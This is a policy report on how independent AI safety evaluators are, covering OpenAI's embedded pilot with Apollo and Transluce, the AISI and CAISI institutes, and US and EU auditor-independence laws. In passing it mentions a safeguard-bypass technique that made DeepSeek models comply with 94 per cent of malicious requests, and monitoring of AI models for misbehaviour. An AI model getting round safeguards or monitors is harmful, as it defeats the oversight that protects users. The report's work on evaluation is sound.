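An evaluator inside a large company doesn't know what to ask for. Thousands of documents may bear on a training run, and the most revealing one may have an unhelpful name. An employee can point to it quickly, explain why the team ignored a warning, or mention a disagreement that the final safety case left out. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

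If employees are afraid to speak, evaluators depend on the documents and people that management selects. They may still reach honest conclusions, but the company has shaped the evidence before they see it. An evaluator could therefore own no shares, accept no payment and have complete editorial control, and still produce a report that closely follows the company's view.

OpenAI's pilot restricts these conversations. Apollo may talk freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer worried about a particular manager would be unlikely to continue on those terms. Von Arx added that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak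 to people who aren't on the list, and pointed to the attestation process for things they learn informally.

OpenAI's published policy on employees who raise concerns forbids retaliation, provides an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. That right does not cover reports to METR or Apollo, which are not government agencies. OpenAI could add a short written rule listing what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it. It could also let employees speak to evaluators without a manager finding out. Evaluators would then have to protect trade secrets themselves, but they already sign confidentiality agreements for that purpose.

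### The argument over Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz considers the agreements good news because OpenAI made them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he thinks they clearly fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that they may satisfy the accord, but takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise. He hopes the pilot will instead be a step towards keeping it.

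Korbak was harsher, calling Altman's phrase "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and aren't simply "hired to do a specific job". All three dismissed researchers had already said they feared such a retreat. Their dispute with OpenAI is a reason to treat their opinion with caution. That reason doesn't apply to Transluce, which had just signed an agreement with OpenAI and had an incentive to describe it favorably, yet wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

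Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, where these mattered most for its safety claims. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Ahmad has a point about depth, since METR can examine monitoring records for OpenAI's largest training run that many employees probably never see. But the critics' main complaint is that the access is too narrow. An employee who notices something strange can ask a colleague in another team or search old messages, whereas an evaluator with a fixed scope has to request permission and explain why.

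On the ordinary meaning of Altman's words, OpenAI has not kept the pledge, though it still may. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and visits of four months and six weeks also fall some way short of that.

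Anthropic has come closer on access, but OpenAI offers Apollo better terms on publication than Anthropic gave METR. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report, whereas OpenAI has promised Apollo not to seek redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce doesn't have this advantage, because OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what their agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also accused Apollo of trying to influence decisions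 while the two sides were still talking.

Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. Apollo planned to work in two stages, starting with a report on training, so OpenAI might have meant to give the rest of the access later. Even so, one part of one model's training would be too little to confirm the first claim, and would give almost no evidence of whether models had misbehaved during internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess Apollo's four claims and was less than OpenAI had promised in November.

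Apollo accepted the pilot even though, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it had already said that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. No law obliged OpenAI to let Apollo in, so the alternative was no access. Apollo's public complaint was a sign of independence, because it risked annoying the company that controls the rest of its access. By going public, Apollo also warned readers about the pilot's narrow scope months before any report could appear.

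How the dispute ends also matters to OpenAI's case against government-led oversight. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted such oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. Legislators will find that alternative less persuasive if OpenAI can sign an agreement and then decide how little the evaluators may see.

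## Government institutes as evaluators

Public evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest because they don't charge developers fees or own shares in them. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost its early access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has stopped publishing its research and is part of the government that made the request.

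### Who pays and who grants access

Taxpayers fund both institutes. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
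| Basis of access to unreleased models | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses what to test? | Mainly AISI | CAISI, partly on instructions from the administration |
| Publication | Publishes research; aims to give developers its findings before release | Had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026 |

Neither institute appears to have published its agreements with developers in full, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may veto a report or remove parts of it. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. Private evaluators such as Transluce now disclose more about their terms than the two institutes do.

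### Seventeen days without access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would normally have tested such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

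The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models.

AISI lost access because a foreign government wanted to go first, and nothing suggests that AISI had offended anyone. Its financial independence from the companies did not protect it. AISI's staff now have a reason to think about how the US government, as well as the companies, will receive a finding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and suggest that it put more effort into other work.

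The voluntary system had failed at least once before. In 2024 a parliamentary committee worried about reports that AISI could not get some of the models that developers had promised to share when they met at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Access improved later. In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent leading models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The White House made its request less than three months later.

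### Testing without certifying

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been careful not to present its tests as government approval. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when AISI was called the AI Safety Institute, describes the science as too new for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. An evaluation is a "snapshot" of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. A developer that advertises testing by the British government therefore claims too much if it implies that the government has approved the model.

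According to the same document, AISI needs a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further in order to do the work well. It also needs the developer's own test results and guarantees that the developer won't log AISI's questions. Without such guarantees, a developer could learn the test questions from AISI's use of the model, much as OpenAI could see the questions in FrontierMath.

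Time is as important as access. AISI planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that need manual work and some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by this timetable was enough time for little more than the automated tests.

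To save time, AISI writes and reviews its methods and a draft of the report before the model arrives. This also protects its independence, because an evaluator who has already fixed the scoring and the form of the headline results has fewer chances to reinterpret an awkward finding in the developer's favour, even unconsciously.

AISI argues that third-party evaluators often gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest. It also wants to be a "constructive partner" to developers by helping them fix weaknesses before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so the partnership has practical value. But AISI depends on these developers for access to their next models.

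### Shared money, projects and staff

AISI and the companies it tests also jointly fund some research. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on AI alignment, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. OpenAI joined later. The companies' contributions support outside researchers rather than AISI's testers, so this is a weaker tie than a fee, but AISI could still lose a backer's support for the fund if that company became unhappy.

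The British government has other interests in the companies whose models AISI tests. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 about using AI in public services, and one with OpenAI that July which covered possible investment in British data centres. AISI's parent department is responsible for both attracting that investment and testing the models. AISI has also given money to METR and Epoch AI, so when AISI and METR agree, they are not two completely separate sources.

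CAISI works closely with industry by design. Its tasks include helping companies develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so an agency that used DualChem to assess a Meta model ought to mention Meta's stake.

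People also move between the institutes and the companies. Geoffrey Irving joined AISI after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the first director of the American institute left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon after. AISI has to recruit from the companies because few other people have the skills. It also pays less than the private sector, which makes a later job at one of the companies more tempting.

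Government ethics rules restrict some of these ties more strictly than private evaluators' own policies do. In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to take part in an official matter that affects their financial interests. Regulations exempt individual shareholdings of up to $15,000, but only in publicly traded companies. The law also applies when officials are negotiating for a job. Without a government waiver, a CAISI employee could not evaluate Anthropic while discussing a job there, as a METR evaluator did in November.

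British civil servants must declare relevant interests. The rules on business appointments may require those who have dealt with a company to get permission before joining it within a year of leaving government, or two years if they were senior. The government can impose a wait or restrict what they do in the new job. These rules cover moves out of government better than moves into it. A new recruit's friendships and professional loyalties at a former employer are mostly left to managers, as they are at METR.

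### Two published evaluations

In 2025, AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic published a summary in the model's system card. Readers learn from it that a public body tested the model before release and roughly how long it had. But Anthropic controls the system card, where the summary appears among many pages of the company's own results. A fuller declaration would also have disclosed the terms of access, who had final say over the summary, and that Anthropic was helping to pay for a research fund that AISI ran.

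CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, had almost none of these problems. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI ran them on its own systems and needed nothing from the company. CAISI compared three of them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

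The problem for CAISI's independence was its relationship with the government. CAISI disclosed that it was responding to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". The companies that made the American models also had testing agreements with CAISI.

The 94 per cent figure could still be right, and other researchers can check it by downloading the same models. But a reader who checked only for DeepSeek funding, equity and editorial control would have rated CAISI fully independent, even though the administration it worked for plainly preferred one result.

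### Political pressure

Concern about CAISI has since grown. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Other signs of instability are public. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

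Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that they have done so, but readers can hardly detect such changes when the centre publishes no report. Others argue that a closer relationship with the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, which it needs. They may be right about the money, but a closer relationship would also make CAISI's results look more like the administration's.

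NIST wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of institutes. An evaluator with that task has a stake in how American models compare with foreign ones.

Political influence on AISI is less visible, but the institute has no more legal protection from it. In November 2026, its directors described AI's growing risks to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His request made the warning public, but a prime minister could also ask the institute to delay publication. The same announcement offered AISI's help to companies that want independent evaluation and set up a cabinet committee to pursue AI's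 opportunities as well as manage its risks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to take on a commercial role, helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI has the expertise to do this, but it would then be promoting firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty, and might find it awkward to publish a result showing that one of them had missed something.

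### The case for legal powers

Only a state can make a developer give an unwanted evaluator access to its systems. A state can also protect evaluators from lawsuits and protect employees from being fired for talking to them. None of the private evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI has that backing.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of statutory powers over access, the lack of independent verification of safety claims, and weak protection for whistleblowers. In the United States, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to CyberScoop's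 *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might delay its launch there. If the White House repeated its September request, the developer would also have to choose between the two governments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that an American executive order has already strengthened the state's claim to see a model before anyone else.

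Legislation can also give an evaluator less power than expected. The British government earlier promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Such a law might make AISI harder to abolish without letting it require developers to provide models.

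Worry about politics is a reason to design a public evaluator carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving access to the companies' goodwill. Britain's air accident investigators work within the Department for Transport, which also wants a thriving aviation industry. The law nevertheless makes them functionally independent, gives them access to the evidence and requires them to publish their final reports. Parliament could give AISI similar protection, with a fixed term for its director and a short list of permitted reasons for redaction. CAISI needs such protection even more if Congress gives it a role in licensing private evaluators.

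### What the international network advises

AISI and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests, but not how to interpret the results.

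The network's advice on ties, given by its Canadian member in the post published by ISED, is that evaluators should disclose their relationship with a system's developer or deployer. Readers can then consider possible bias and decide whether they need another independent test. The post also distinguishes three audiences: the public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments can see more sensitive material, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to repair it. Some test questions should stay private, and the post suggests that impartial bodies, including the network's members, are well placed to hold them.

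The advice is sensible but general, and it isn't binding because it comes from one member's blog post. It also focuses on the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which suits private evaluators better than public ones. CAISI, for example, had no relationship with DeepSeek to disclose. It would be more useful for a government institute to disclose who asked for the evaluation, whether ministers or White House officials saw a draft, and whether anyone outside the institute changed or delayed it.

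## How laws define an independent AI auditor

A government that doesn't want to test AI systems itself can require developers to hire outside auditors, or it can license auditors and let developers decide whether to use them. Either way, legislators have to define independence in words that an official or a court can apply. Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on the subject in 2026, and the European Union already had two sets of rules. Several of these rules ban payment that depends on the audit's result, but none limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer.

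### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act was written for online platforms and search engines, not AI developers, but auditors have been working under its rules since 2023. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their obligations under the Act.

The auditor must have no conflicts of interest with the platform. Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, also sets three specific limits:

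- The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months afterwards.
- The auditor cannot have audited the platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee cannot depend on the result.

The first limit partly meets an objection raised when the law was a draft. In *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021), the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, noted that platforms would pay for their own audits and asked the EU to separate auditing from consulting. The final rule does this only for related services, so a firm can audit a platform's handling of illegal content while advising it on tax. The ten-year limit is also generous, since it allows nine renewals.

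The platform still chooses its auditor. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, the platform must also follow set steps to verify the auditor's independence. The audited company is therefore the first to judge its auditor's conflicts of interest, as OpenAI is with Transluce's staff. But the audit report must include a declaration of interests, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

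Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Several auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, gave negative overall opinions on platforms that had chosen and paid them. These opinions are less harsh than they sound, because under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which supplements Article 37, a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Some auditors reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which left out some of the most disputed questions.

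The first audits show that paid auditors will report clear breaches of specific rules, such as a missing item in a public database. The audits are weaker evidence about how auditors handle judgement calls, such as whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk, and AI safety evaluation depends more on such judgements.

### The EU's code for AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. Developers that sign must have independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing.

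A developer can go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer looks early enough and cannot find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

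Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste scarce evaluators' time. But the developer is the first to judge whether the new model resembles the old one, and it sets the terms of the public call. If good evaluators stay away because the developer offers too little time or demands a veto over their report, the developer may be able to say that it looked and found nobody. The AI Office receives the developer's reasons and would have to work out whether evaluators were unavailable or were put off by the terms.

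The Code's qualifications for an external evaluator cover expertise in the risk and in testing models, information security, and a promise to protect confidential information. None of them concerns fees, shares or former jobs, so an evaluator that earned most of its income from the developer could meet them all.

The Code is stronger on working conditions. It requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and forbids them to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission. That would have prevented much of the trouble with FrontierMath. A developer that ignores the Code does not automatically break the law, but it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

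### Illinois

Illinois went further than any other American state by requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (ISACo, *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, 2026). California and New York also regulate frontier developers but do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

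Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

Under the Act, a developer cannot hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, whichever party holds them. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, for example, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit, although OpenAI could. It is much less clear whether a contract to resell the developer's products counts, so Accenture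 might not qualify to audit Anthropic.

The Act has stricter rules on disclosure. The audit report must name the people who worked on it, list their conflicts of interest, and describe how the auditor manages them. The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

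These rules allow less redaction than the terms of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. But the developer applies the rules itself, and the Act gives the auditor no right to overrule a redaction or publish its own version. Even the state's attorney general receives a redacted copy. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, along with other materials it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

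The auditor determines only whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework. The Act requires the framework to cover certain topics, such as how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, but the developer largely decides what to promise. Suppose one developer promises three weeks of testing for biological risks and does two weeks, while another promises two days and does both. Only the first has broken its framework, even though it tested its model far more thoroughly. Passing the audit therefore does not show that a developer's model is safe.

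A developer that fails to have the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company at the Act's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. The Act has no penalty for an auditor that hides a conflict of interest or does careless work.

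The Act's whistleblower rules protect employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report dangers to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. The rules don't list the auditor as a recipient, so an employee who tells the auditor about a disabled monitor has no clear protection under the Act, even though auditors depend on such conversations.

### California

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither requires a developer to hire anyone.

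AB 1405 has the most detailed test of independence in any of the American laws. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these rules apply to registered auditors:

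- An auditor cannot take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
- An auditor cannot evaluate its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the company.
- People working on an audit cannot look for, discuss or accept a job with the company while they are taking part.
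- For 12 months, an auditor cannot assign a company's former employee to an audit of matters for which that person had material responsibility.

The first rule resembles the accountants' test of how an informed outsider would view a tie. It would probably exclude Accenture from a covered audit of Anthropic, because Accenture sells services based on Anthropic's models. The third rule would have affected the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic in November, if METR had been conducting a covered audit. But METR was estimating how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, which probably falls outside the definition, as does much of the work by evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

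Before passing the bill, legislators weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they had audited. Earlier versions barred an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor could start discussing a job with the company within days of signing the report.

California's licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards when they audit AI systems. Those standards are stricter than AB 1405 in several respects, and a licensing board can discipline people who break them. The Government Operations Agency can remove other auditors from the registry and refer them to the attorney general, after giving them a chance to correct the problem.

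The law is weaker on public disclosure. The agency will publish an auditor's description of its services, its certifications and its methods, but the law doesn't require the auditor to declare its clients or income. The audit report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. The report must describe gaps in the evidence or access, so the company's directors, or a regulator that obtained the report, could see what the auditor couldn't check.

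SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme. By 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO) and on what grounds it can lose that status. Under the final wording, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and has "no operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses when it writes the criteria. An IVO may charge reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the findings.

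An applicant that relied on a developer for most of its income might pass that test, because the text mentions operational and management dependence but not financial dependence. Another criterion requires IVOs to ensure that financial relationships don't affect their judgement, but influence on judgement is harder to measure than a share of income. The agency could address this by limiting the share of income an IVO may receive from a developer. A designated IVO must report annually on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence.

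SB 813 doesn't compel developers to be audited, but they may still have a reason to seek an IVO's approval. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a standard recognised under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

### Connecticut and other states

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), originally HB 5222, will let the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot programme from October 2027 to March 2031.

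The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that each applicant to the pilot proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, its own measurements and its own targets. The department then approves or rejects the application. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, was therefore only partly accurate when it described the pilot as checking AI products against safety standards set by the state. An IVO that proposed easy targets could be entirely independent of developers and still provide very little assurance.

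The analysis does not define independence. Applicants must describe their policies for ensuring independence and avoiding conflicts, and the department can revoke an approval if it finds that an IVO is "not an independent third-party entity". It can also revoke an approval if a verified model causes a harm that the programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The risk of losing approval gives IVOs a reason to be careful that the other American laws do not provide.

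A developer can use an IVO's verification as evidence if someone sues it for personal injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the IVO checked. It loses this benefit if it misled the IVO, acted recklessly or ignored a correction that the IVO required. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

| Rules | Who chooses or approves the auditor | Main disclosure | Main bans | Penalty |
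|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform chooses | Published report with a declaration of interests | Related services within 12 months; more than ten consecutive years; contingent fees | Platform: up to 6% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer chooses | Account to the AI Office | No listed limits on financial ties | Developer: AI Act fines, if it also breaks the Act |
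| Illinois SB 315 | Developer chooses | Published report, with redactions, listing staff conflicts | Financial interest in either direction; contingent payment | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California AB 1405 | Company chooses; state registers | Auditor's services and methods | Impairing relationships; self-review; job talks during the audit; some recent employees | Auditor: removal from the registry |
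| California SB 813 | State designates; use is optional | Annual report to the state, including relevant funding changes | Contingent payment | IVO: loss of designation |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | State approves up to five; use is optional | Annual report to the attorney general | No specific financial limits | IVO: loss of approval |

Two other states are at an earlier stage. Kalkar and colleagues report that Virginia has asked a commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for organisations that are independent of the AI industry as a whole. Taken literally, this requirement would be very strict, because most specialist evaluators get money, computing power or staff from somewhere in the industry.

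### Bills in Congress

No federal law regulated AI auditors as of early December 2026, but members of Congress had proposed several such laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under it, CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit frontier models twice a year for catastrophic risks. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

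The FRONTIER AI Act followed in July. The version that Kalkar and colleagues describe would require very large developers to have an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. Trahan has since revised the bill. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which surveyed Congress on 4 December.

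Transformer lists two other major proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would not choose or pay them. Each of the three proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

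Federal licensing would stop a developer from hiring an unqualified firm, but the developer could still choose the most lenient licensed firm unless the law also assigned auditors to companies. If CAISI issued the licences, an IVO that wanted to keep its licence would have to consider the administration's preferences as well as the developer's, because the White House can influence CAISI.

Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules only if that law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A weaker federal law would therefore not automatically replace the state's audits.

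### One evaluator under six sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator called Tarn Assurance earns $10 million a year, $3 million of it from testing one developer's models. It owns no shares in the developer. Four months ago it hired two of the developer's employees, a recruiter and an engineer who helped write the developer's safety framework. Both have sold their shares in the developer. The developer now wants Tarn to audit its compliance with that framework.

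| Rules | 30% of income | The two new employees | Would Tarn qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, if the client were a platform | No cap, but related work in the past year disqualifies it | No specific rule | Probably not, if its earlier testing was a related service |
| EU Code of Practice, for model testing | Not among the qualifications | Not among the qualifications | Yes, if it has the skills and security |
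| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear, because "financial interest" has no definition | No ban, but the report must list conflicts of staff on the audit | Probably |
| California AB 1405 | No cap, but the tie must not be likely to impair independence | The engineer cannot work on the audit for another eight months | Probably, without the engineer |
| California SB 813 | No cap; the agency will set the criteria | Not mentioned | The agency would decide |
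| Connecticut HB 5222 | No stated rule | No stated rule | The department would decide |

Tarn gets 30 per cent of its income from the developer, twice the 15 per cent at which international accounting rules start to require safeguards. Yet it could probably still audit the developer in Illinois, the only one of the three states that requires an audit. A court there might decide that that share of income is a financial interest. But the Act expressly allows payment for the audit, and a judge could reasonably conclude that ordinary fees for other testing are no different.

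The answers change if Tarn was paid to help write the framework. AB 1405 would then bar the whole firm from the audit, because Tarn would be checking its own work. Illinois has no express rule against this, so any bar would have to come from its requirement of an "independent audit".

None of the three states clearly requires Tarn to publish the 30 per cent figure. Illinois requires disclosure of conflicts of interest among the people on the audit, but a firm's dependence on a client does not clearly count as one. California's IVOs must report changes in their funding, so Tarn might not have to report a share that stayed the same. Transluce's voluntary policy provides for more disclosure of its funding sources than any of these laws would require.

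A cap on income would exclude most specialists from frontier work, as it did the hypothetical firm Calder Assurance. Compulsory disclosure would exclude nobody and would add one line to the Illinois report.

### Too few auditors and too few standards

Critics of these laws doubt that enough suitable auditors exist. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of auditors as small and warn that its overlap with the staff of frontier companies could create an intellectual "monoculture". A strict independence rule would shrink the pool further.

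In Illinois the shortage may be manageable, because only a handful of companies are large enough to need an audit and they have until 2028 to arrange one. The EU's Code excuses developers who can't find an evaluator. California's route for accountants could bring in many more people, but most of them have never tested a model. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that one group of experts understands evidence and professional scepticism and another understands how AI systems fail, but neither has fully learned the other's work.

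The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber warned legislators that a registry without standards would encourage poor audits and breed distrust. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* records that technology trade associations had also opposed an earlier version of the bill.

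The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but its objection is reasonable. The final law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for many AI risks there are none. A buyer could mistake registration for proof of quality, although the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The objection applies less to the rules on independence, because an auditor can avoid job talks with a client even if there is no agreed way to measure deception in a model.

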